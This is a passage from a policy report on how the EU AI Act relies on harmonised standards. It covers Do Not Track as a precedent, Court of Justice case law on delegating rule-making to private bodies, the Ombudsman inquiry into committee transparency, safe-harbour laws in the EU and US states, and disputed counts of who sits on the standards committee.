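The group failed at the second task. Privacy advocates wanted websites to stop collecting most data about people who sent the signal. Advertisers were willing to stop showing those people targeted advertisements but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences. The dispute worsened in 2012, when Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a setting users had not chosen did not express their wishes. Microsoft earned much less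 from online advertising than Google did, so the default would have cost Google more.

Jonathan Mayer, a prominent privacy advocate, left the group in July 2013, and the main American advertising alliance left that September. The W3C closed the group in January 2019, noting that too few websites had adopted the standard. Apple removed the setting from its browser soon afterwards, partly because websites could use the signal to help recognise people.

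Critics of the AI Act's reliance on standards can use this case to argue that a consensus body can't settle a conflict over values when one side loses money from any meaningful agreement. Of the five cases, this one best supports the claim drawn from it. American officials had encouraged the project, but no law required a result, and advertisers, who preferred no standard to a strict one, could continue as before while the talks dragged on.

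Later events in California suggest that Do Not Track needed legal force to work. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, appeared in 2020, and the state's privacy law requires many businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honour the signal. Global Privacy Control covers less than privacy advocates had wanted from Do Not Track, but legislators and regulators decided what it meant, so advertisers could not block it by refusing to agree.

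The AI Act falls between these two examples. It will bind companies even if they can't agree on a standard, but it leaves a committee to interpret words such as "acceptable", much as the W3C group had to interpret "track".

### Why safety standards differ from network standards

Do Not Track also allows an unusual comparison, because one working group handled both a technical format and a protection for users. The group agreed on the format of the signal, which browsers and websites had to share for it to work at all, and every major browser could send it by the end of 2012. The group could not agree on what websites owed their visitors. A website could ignore that rule and still work, and it earned more from advertising if it did.

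The other difference is how people discover that a standard has failed. Companies could see in the late 1980s that TCP/IP products connected their computers and that OSI products were late, so they bought TCP/IP. A person who turned on Do Not Track saw the same web pages as before and could not tell which sites had honoured the request.

Wi-Fi is an even better example, because it needed both compatibility and security. In 2001, researchers published a practical way to break WEP, its first encryption method. WEP networks still connected laptops as well as before, and many people kept using them for years. The 802.11i standard that beat WAPI in the ISO vote also had a serious flaw, which researchers made public in 2017, more than a decade after the vote. In both cases, buyers could judge whether the equipment connected, but it took specialists to find out whether it was secure.

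Faveri and colleagues distinguish technical interoperability, in which systems work together, from regulatory interoperability, in which different countries' rules are consistent. A company that sells AI in 30 countries would rather pass one set of safety tests than 30, so it does have a reason to want a common standard, though a lax one would save it at least as much as a strict one.

Some safety failures are also easy to see, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because a user can publish the conversation. But if a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 12 per cent of suitable women and 8 per cent of suitable men, each applicant sees only their own rejection. Someone has to collect and compare the results to find the disparity, so the standard or the law must give an outsider access to the data.

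## Court rulings and legal analysis of delegation to private bodies

The AI Act leaves a standards committee to decide how much a recruitment tool's results may differ between men and women. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU may delegate such a decision to a private body. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not yet ruled on a standard written for the AI Act, so both sides rely on older judgments in cases about scrap metal, crushed stone and toys.

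### Meroni and the limits of delegation

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, delegated the scheme to two bodies under Belgian private law. They calculated how much Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, owed, and the High Authority ordered it to pay. Meroni challenged the order and won in 1958.

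The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, but the two private bodies did not, so it had in effect delegated more power than it held. The Court also objected to the bodies' wide discretion. It held that a public authority may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", and must be able to check their use against objective criteria it has set. A delegate with wide discretion substitutes its own choices for those of the authority that is supposed to be accountable.

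A committee that works out how to measure the heat of a kettle's handle, under a law that sets the maximum temperature, would easily pass this test, but one that decides which risks to job applicants are "acceptable" would probably fail, if the test applies.

The Meroni doctrine may not apply to harmonised standards. The company Meroni had to pay its bill, whereas companies don't have to follow these standards. CEN also doesn't need the EU's permission to write standards, and a standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it. On this view, the Commission has not delegated anything. The 1958 judgment could not settle whether a voluntary standard that gives legal advantages to those who follow it counts as delegated power, and the Court has not settled the question since.

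In 2014 the Court loosened the Meroni doctrine when it allowed ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, to restrict short selling in emergencies, under legislation that set out in some detail when it could act. But the judges pointed out that ESMA was a public EU body and that the bodies in Meroni were private, so the ruling helps standards committees less than it helps EU agencies.

### James Elliott and standards as EU law

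A new youth centre in Dublin cracked because the crushed stone under its floors contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The builder, James Elliott Construction, paid for repairs and sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt. Under Irish law, the supplier had implicitly promised stone of "merchantable quality". CEN had a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what role the standard should play in the dispute.

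In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that a standard written by a private organisation was part of EU law, which meant the Court could interpret it. The standard implemented an EU directive, and the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and given the result legal effect by citing it.

However, the Court held that the presumption of conformity was meant to let products circulate freely in the EU, and did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had breached its contract with the builder. If the same reasoning applies to AI, an employer whose recruitment tool meets a harmonised standard on bias could still lose a discrimination case.

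In James Elliott, the Court did not decide whether it can strike down a harmonised standard as well as interpret it. It also did not apply the Meroni test, though its reasoning makes the test harder to avoid. The Court treated a private standard as law largely because the Commission controls the process. That reasoning is weak if the Commission's control is superficial, but if the Commission controls every choice in a standard, there is little point in delegating the drafting.

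In 2022, the Court held that an EU law was not invalid merely because industry had helped to write the standards it relied on. The law required manufacturers to measure the tar and nicotine from cigarettes by ISO methods that tobacco companies had helped to write. A Dutch foundation objected that the measuring machines left open tiny holes in the filter, which smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so the results understated what people inhale. The Court added that a standard the EU had not published could not bind the general public, although it could bind companies with access to the text.

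### Public.Resource.Org and the right to read standards

National standards bodies sell most European standards, and many people cannot easily afford them. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth described a test for nickel released by objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal in 2021.

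The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024. EU institutions may withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless there is an "overriding public interest" in releasing it. The Court found such an interest because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires. It also recognised that following a voluntary standard is sometimes the only practical way for a company to show that it complies.

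Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the Court, had argued that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. The Court decided the case without ruling on that question. It also had no reason to consider drafts, minutes or lists of committee members, since the two organisations had asked only for finished standards.

The ruling has disrupted the supply of harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, reported in *Common Specifications* (2025) that the Commission had received none for citation since March 2024. ISO and IEC, which earn money from their copyright, were in litigation with the Commission. A European AI standard that copied an SC 42 text could run into the same dispute.

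### The case against committees deciding on rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standards bodies. They also pointed out that the European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard. The lack of a veto had mattered less when harmonised standards covered products such as lifts and toys.

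Fairness is harder because the committee has to decide which test to use as well as where to set the limit. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. A perfectly accurate tool would select those 100 people. It would pass a test that compares error rates but fail one that requires equal selection rates. To select 50 of each, it would have to reject 10 suitable men and accept 10 unsuitable women. If past discrimination has distorted the employer's idea of who is suitable, the test for equal selection rates may still be the better one.

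Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024) that the members of a standards committee have no democratic mandate to choose an answer to a disputed ethical question. If the committee writes down only what everyone already agrees on, as one large standards body has usually done, the standard will be vague on the hard points and developers will decide them. Laux and colleagues prefer standards that require companies to run minimum tests and publish the results, so that people closer to each use of a system can judge it. Published results could help a city council reject a supplier with bad error rates, but they would do less for a job applicant, who usually can't choose which tool an employer uses.

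Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), question whether fundamental rights are suited to regulation through technical standards. A committee can set a limit for a chemical in a toy in advance, but courts weigh the circumstances of each case to decide whether an interference with a right is justified.

Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that in 2025 the Dutch human rights institute, and then France's equalities regulator, found that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a striking gender gap in who was shown the advertisements. A standard, by contrast, has to set its test before anyone has seen such effects. The draft European standard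 on bias, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October 2026.

This objection applies mainly to standards that set the acceptable gender gap. It is weaker against a standard that specifies how companies should look for a gap and leaves courts to decide whether the gap is lawful.

### The defence

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that setting harmonised standards requires industry's technical expertise, and that companies are the main users of those standards. That expertise includes knowing how to measure a recruitment tool's errors, but it doesn't determine how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

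Defenders also stress that standards are voluntary, although for some biometric systems the AI Act requires an outside assessment if the provider does not apply harmonised standards. The provider makes that choice, and applicants whom its software rejects have no say in it.

The Commission's review before citation is a more substantial safeguard. For most standards the Commission can use outside consultants, but for AI it decided to rely on its own staff, supported by its in-house research centre. One criterion on their checklist is that a harmonised standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. That works if the law sets a limit and the standard explains how to measure it, but if the law says only "acceptable", a company cannot work out from the standard what is enough unless the standard interprets that word.

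Formal objections give Parliament and member states less control, because the Commission decides the outcome. Germany objected to standards for wooden and sports flooring because they lacked an adequate way to assess emissions of dangerous substances. The Commission did not give Germany what it wanted, so Germany went to court, where it lost its final appeal in December 2020. Parliament has less power over a limit set in a standard than over one set in a law, which it could vote down.

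These safeguards give the Commission and the courts more control than critics sometimes suggest. Whether they satisfy Meroni depends on how closely the Commission examines the substance of a standard. The Commission accepts a duty of "detailed monitoring" but maintains that it may not interfere with technical content.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to find out who was writing the AI standards. It told the European Commission that there were no public minutes or lists of participants, and asked whether this allowed for democratic control. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025) that transparency was a key principle for standards organisations and part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. It added that it was not responsible for what the standards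 bodies produced or how they produced it, and that data protection and copyright prevented it from publishing the minutes.

In May 2025 the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was drafting EN 18286. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied to the request in August that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The group did not ask the Commission to review this answer.

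EU law gives the public a right to documents that an institution holds. The European Commission later explained that CEN and CENELEC held JTC 21's papers on their own platform. It said that five officials from the AI Office unit in charge of regulation, and a few colleagues elsewhere, could open the committee's folders with personal logins. Because the Commission does not count these papers as its own, the public cannot obtain them from the Commission, even though officials who supervise the work can read them.

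The complaint built on the two recent judgments. If harmonised standards are part of EU law, Corporate Europe Observatory argued, the principles of openness and accountability must apply to the way they come about. It also argued that large companies dominated the work, and the two sides dispute the numbers. It wanted the Commission to do the following:

- publish the experts' affiliations;
- make consultants declare which clients they represent;
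- make the minutes and working documents public;
- improve the balance of interests on the committee.

The group's model was the set of rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on policy.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She found the Commission's denial of responsibility hard to reconcile with the case law. She also wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. She did not mention Meroni, but the 1958 judgment restricts this kind of power.

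The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the result, and listed improvements it had made after James Elliott, such as a new template for requests and a guide for the officials who check standards. The list included its handbook on standardisation, although the edition it cited dates from 2015, the year before the judgment. On AI, it pointed to its officials' work in JTC 21 and to CEN and CENELEC's duty to report every six months, including on how they had involved small firms and civil society.

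The Commission refused to release drafts, minutes or agendas. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so in its view the Public.Resource.Org judgment does not cover these documents. It concluded that there could be no overriding public interest in releasing them under that judgment, and that it had to withhold them because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

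The conclusion goes further than the premise, because Public.Resource.Org established one ground for an overriding public interest without ruling out others. In 2018 the EU's lower court held that Parliament could not routinely withhold papers from its closed negotiations with member states on draft laws, which were not yet law either. That precedent does not settle the matter, since standards do not go through the legislative procedure, but it weakens the idea that the public has no legitimate interest in a rule until it takes effect.

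The Commission also rejected the expert-group model because its rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude engineers from companies that provide AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying all the rules, but it does not apply to publishing the engineers' employers. On that option, the Commission wrote only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and its code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what. Such rules may help engineers to speak frankly, but a list of employers would not reveal what anyone had said. CEN-CENELEC's own examples of openness included a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

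Anjinho was not satisfied on this point. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission could require more openness from the standards bodies.

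The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026, six weeks after EN 18286 gained legal effect. She found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of standards before citation was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for writing such important texts should be transparent, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage standards bodies to be more open.

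The decision goes against the claim that the Commission was failing in its duties. It affects JTC 21 itself less, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies and her suggestions do not bind the Commission. Only a court can settle whether the public has a right to the minutes.

The Commission interprets the law as now allowing anyone to request the text of EN 18286 from it, but the record of who argued for which clause is still not public. Without that record, outsiders can hardly apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires showing that companies sought a weaker rule and helped bring it about. It is also hard for JTC 21 to show that it was not captured.

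### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, propose taking contested subjects away from the standards bodies, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would still write standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would oversee the rules where a provider's interests conflict with those of other people, or where protecting those people is politically controversial. It would issue these rules as common specifications after a more open and participatory process.

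Article 41 of the AI Act already allows common specifications, but only as a fallback. The Commission must first request a standard, and may adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that does not comply with the request or does too little for fundamental rights. It also cannot adopt them if a cited standard already covers the same requirements or is expected to within a reasonable time. Yeung and Shaw saw JTC 21's missed deadline in August 2025 as an opportunity. Their proposal to choose common specifications from the start would require the EU to change the law.

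Common specifications would have a clearer source of authority. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, civil society and academics, and a committee of member states votes on the text. A provider that departs from the specifications must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. Parliament still has no veto, so officials would control the rules more than elected representatives would.

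Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, argues that it is unclear who would draft common specifications and whether the process would be as open as the one for harmonised standards, where the Commission consults interested parties and member states before sending a request. It notes that ten sector-specific EU laws already provide for common specifications and that the Commission has proposed adding them to sixteen more. The board wants them limited to well-defined exceptions. The wider system may change too. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a replacement for the 2012 standardisation regulation.

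The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for AI and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Yeung and Shaw make the stronger argument about authority. A public body that has to defend its rules in court should decide how to divide a burden between companies and the people their products affect. But legal analysis can't establish that the Commission would choose a better test for bias than JTC 21. The Commission might need many of the same engineers to write the test, and a lawful, well-documented procedure can still produce one that misses most discrimination. To compare the two bodies' rules, researchers would have to audit recruitment tools built to each set and count the suitable applicants the tools reject.

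## Laws that protect developers who follow standards

The EU and some American states give AI developers limited legal protection for following standards. A presumption requires the developer's opponent to prove that the developer broke the law. An affirmative defence requires the developer to prove something, such as that it followed a named framework, and then protects it from liability even if it did break the law. Lawyers call either one a safe harbour when it shields a company from some liability. The statutes differ most in whose claims they block.

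### What Article 40 presumes

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* gives the current text of the AI Act's main rule on standards. A high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, as far as the standard covers them. Those requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Following a standard on data therefore creates no presumption about cybersecurity, and a provider that follows only part of a standard gets the presumption only for that part.

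Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely. For example, an annex might match one clause on checking data for bias to the whole of Article 10, which also deals with where the data came from. The provider would then claim the presumption for all of Article 10, and an authority would reply that the clause covers only bias.

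The committee wrote EN 18286 to support the quality management duty in Article 17, which is in Section 3, but the presumption in Article 40(1) covers only Section 2. On a strict reading, developers who follow the standard therefore get no presumption that they have met that duty. Legislators evidently assumed a wider reading, because a paragraph they added to Article 40 in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections. The Commission presumably assumed the same when it cited the standard. A court would probably agree, but none has had to decide the question.

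### How an authority can overcome the presumption

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity. An authority might show that the company didn't follow the standard because it wrote the required procedures and then ignored them. It might show that the standard doesn't cover the requirement in dispute. Or it can accept that the company followed the standard and prove that the system breaks the law anyway, because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, the presumption does not remove the duty to comply with the law.

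The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* sets out the procedure. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It must then tell the Commission and the other member states whether it attributes the breach to a shortcoming in a harmonised standard. If the Commission agrees that the standard is at fault, it starts the formal objection procedure, which can end the standard's legal effect for everybody.

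A system can also comply with the Act and still do harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds such a system must require the company to remove the risk, after consulting the national body responsible for fundamental rights. The company has broken no rule, so it can't be fined for a breach, but it may have to redesign the system to keep selling it.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

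The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. Suppose a company launches such a tool in 2028 and follows EN 18286 fully. An investigation then finds that the tool wrongly rejects 12 per cent of suitable women and 8 per cent of suitable men.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) applies the rules for high-risk hiring systems from 2 December 2027 and exempts any model already on the market by then until its design changes significantly. A company that first sold a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling new copies to private employers without meeting these rules, so it would have no use for a presumption of conformity.

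If the wider reading of Article 40 is right, the company in the example can claim that the authority should assume its quality management system meets Article 17. It can also show the authority its records of how it handled data, testing and complaints.

The company cannot claim the same presumption for the tool's data or accuracy. As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard published in the Official Journal, according to an update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Unless more are published before the launch, the company must make its own case that it met the remaining requirements. The Act lets providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to check that case beforehand.

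The gap between women and men does not by itself prove a breach. Article 10 requires the provider to look for likely biases in its data and take appropriate measures against them, but it does not require equal error rates. The authority would want to know whether the company tested for a gap, what it found and what it did next.

Privacy law is a weak reason not to test AI systems for bias. The EU does not include a person's sex among its specially protected categories of data. For categories it does include, such as ethnic origin, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a new rule that lets providers use the data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

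Article 40 does not affect rejected applicants' separate claims. A rejected woman can sue the employer under equality law, and the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination does not depend on fault. The employer therefore cannot defeat her claim by showing that its supplier was well run. It can try to justify the tool as an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, but EN 18286 does not cover that question.

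Her harder problem is getting evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. Public bodies that enforce equality law can get more, because the AI Act lets them request a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. The records that EN 18286 requires a company to keep may then be used against it, for example if a test report shows that managers knew about the gap and sold the tool anyway.

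The EU's new product liability directive would not help her either. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, but does not presume that a product was sound because it met the rule. A manufacturer can escape liability if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect, but that is hard to argue about a voluntary standard, since the company was free to do something safer.

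### General-purpose models

Article 40 also covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As of October 2026, these providers had no harmonised standard to follow, and according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet asked for one.

Under *Article 55.2* (myctrl.tools), providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that use neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. But the code brings no presumption of conformity, as DLA Piper (2025) noted when it was published. In 2026, legislators removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act, explaining that codes with so little legal effect did not need it.

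A company that signs the code still knows in advance what the Commission regards as adequate, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But if the Commission decides that a signatory broke the Act, the company can't argue that the law presumed it had complied.

### The American laws

Until May 2026, Colorado had the best-known American safe harbour for AI. Its 2024 act required developers of high-risk systems, and the companies that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. To use the act's safe-harbour defence, a company had to discover and cure its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and it also had to be otherwise in compliance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a recognised equivalent.

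The defence was never used. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Legislators voted to replace the act, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, as LawFuel reports, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it.

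Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that Colorado dropped the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programme and the affirmative defences. The firm thinks the loss of the defences matters less than it appears. That is plausible, because a company with no duty to prevent discrimination under the act needs a defence less. Older anti-discrimination laws still apply, and following NIST or ISO gives no special defence under them.

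Texas kept its defence, but the developer of the hiring tool in the European example might never need it. The state's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent.

The Texas statute protects a developer only if it discovers the violation itself, so following NIST's framework is not enough. The developer can discover the violation through feedback, testing, following state guidelines or internal review. Only a developer that relies on internal review must also show that it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. All developers get 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue.

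California's SB 53 contains no comparable defence. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that publicly commits to a standard therefore risks a penalty if it fails to follow it.

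Some bills would give developers far more protection. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. The RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate the same year, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical details and do not act recklessly. In Illinois, SB 3444 of 2026 would shield frontier developers from liability even for disasters that kill 100 people, if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Protection under the RISE Act and the Illinois bill depends more on publishing information than on following any standard.

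### Compliance as a defence in court

Complying with an official safety rule is usually not a complete defense in American courts. Ford's Pinto met the federal safety rules in force when Ford built it, which did not yet include a rear-impact test for fuel tanks. After a Pinto caught fire in a rear collision, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981. Following a voluntary standard is unlikely to give a developer more protection than following federal rules gave Ford.

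Compliance can block a claim, but only when a federal law displaces state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a patient's claims over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a full safety review. Such reviews took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that had gone through a shorter procedure, which took about 20 hours and mostly compared a device with older ones. A company's assessment of its own hiring tool gives a court much less to rely on than either procedure.

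There are few AI cases, and most have concerned questions other than compliance with standards. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by age, race and disability. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it, and in 2025 she let older applicants pursue their age claim together. Workday obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025, but neither ruling depended on how well the company managed its AI. European courts have not yet applied Article 40 to a high-risk system because the duties for such systems are not yet in force.

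### Paperwork or safeguards

Critics argue that safe harbours reward paperwork, and they have a good example in the French breast implant maker PIP. The German inspection firm TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested the implants. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling them with industrial silicone. Most companies do not deceive their inspectors as PIP did, but the case shows how little a review of procedures may reveal about a product, and EN 18286 also deals with procedures.

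Defenders of these laws reply that many companies would do even less without a reward. Ohio used this reasoning in 2018, when it gave companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

A simplified example shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a hiring tool does 10 million euros of harm to applicants each year, and its developer pays a fifth of that in damages because most applicants never learn why they were rejected. Following a standard costs the developer 1 million and reduces the harm by 4 million. An audit of rejected applicants, which the standard does not require, costs 0.2 million and reduces the harm by 2 million. The table shows the developer's total cost under different legal rules, in millions of euros, with its cheapest choice in bold.

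| Developer's choice | Harm to applicants | No protection | Full immunity for following the standard | Damages cut by 40% for following the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Audit only | 8 | **1.80** | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Standard only | 6 | 2.20 | **1.00** | 1.72 |
| Both | 4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | **1.68** |

Full immunity gets the developer to adopt the standard but gives it no reason to pay for the audit, and injured applicants receive nothing. A partial reduction in liability gets the developer to adopt the standard and pay for the audit. The result depends on how much the standard leaves out. If the audit reduced the harm by 5 million instead of 2 million, applicants would be worse off under full immunity than under no protection, because they would suffer 6 million in harm instead of 5 million. Legislators rarely know these numbers, which is a reason to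 prefer weaker protection. Article 40 is fairly weak, since it helps a company against regulators but doesn't affect victims' claims.

Safe harbours can also freeze the duty of care at the level a standard sets. The tugboat owners in the *T.J. Hooper* case would have won if a statute had protected every owner who followed an industry standard, and the standard had not mentioned radios. EN 18286 could have a milder version of this effect, because companies can rely on it for as long as the Commission keeps its reference in the Official Journal, and the committee has five years to review it.

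Texas tries to avoid the problem by referring to the most recent version of NIST's text. That keeps the defence up to date, but it also lets a federal agency change the meaning of a state law. In July 2025 the White House called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, so a defence available in discrimination cases may depend on a text that covers discrimination less.

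## Counts of who sits on the committees

Companies have a reason to help write standards that give them legal protection, and economic theory predicts that those with a lot at stake will fill the committees. Two counts from 2025 conflict on whether this has happened in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, found that most of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. According to the European Commission, the committee's own questionnaire showed a majority from outside industry.

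### Searching LinkedIn for members

JTC 21's secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a list of members, so the group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whose involvement others had described in posts, and a few from sources such as conference biographies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, gives these totals for the 143 people it found:

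| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not explained | 29 | 20% |

The article's description of its method does not cover the last 29. They could be public officials, staff of standards bodies, or people whose employer was unclear.

The list is also incomplete. The European Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so at least 57 were missing. If there were exactly 200, the share working for companies or consultancies would be between 39 per cent, if none of the missing 57 did, and 68 per cent, if all of them did. The count therefore can't establish whether there was a corporate majority.

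Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. But consultants seem more likely to do so than civil servants, because advertising committee work can win them clients. Several of the group's sources still thought the list looked accurate, and the Commission conceded in the same reply that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The Commission had no official figures, but it could see a membership list with contact details, and a work email address often reveals the employer.

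The numbers give less support to the article's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Together they are about a tenth of the 143, so if the largest technology companies dominate JTC 21, they don't do it by headcount. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee.

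### The committee's own questionnaire

Representatives of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the consumer organisation ANEC lead JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. On 14 March 2025 the task group sent the committee's experts a questionnaire on matters such as their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" made up more than half of the experts.

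The Ombudsman had asked for separate numbers for industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and academia. The Commission gave only this combined result, with no percentage and no response rate.

The full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform. In September, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced that the next issue would present a synthesis. The November issue contained none, and in December ETUC listed the subjects the survey covered but gave no figures.

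A missing response rate matters because a modest difference in who replies can reverse the result. Suppose 120 of 200 experts come from industry and 80 from elsewhere. If 48 of the 120 and 52 of the 80 reply, the survey will show 52 per cent from outside industry, when the true share is 40 per cent. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. But the trade unionists and consumer advocates who ran the survey want more seats, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate their own side's numbers.

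### Could both counts be right?

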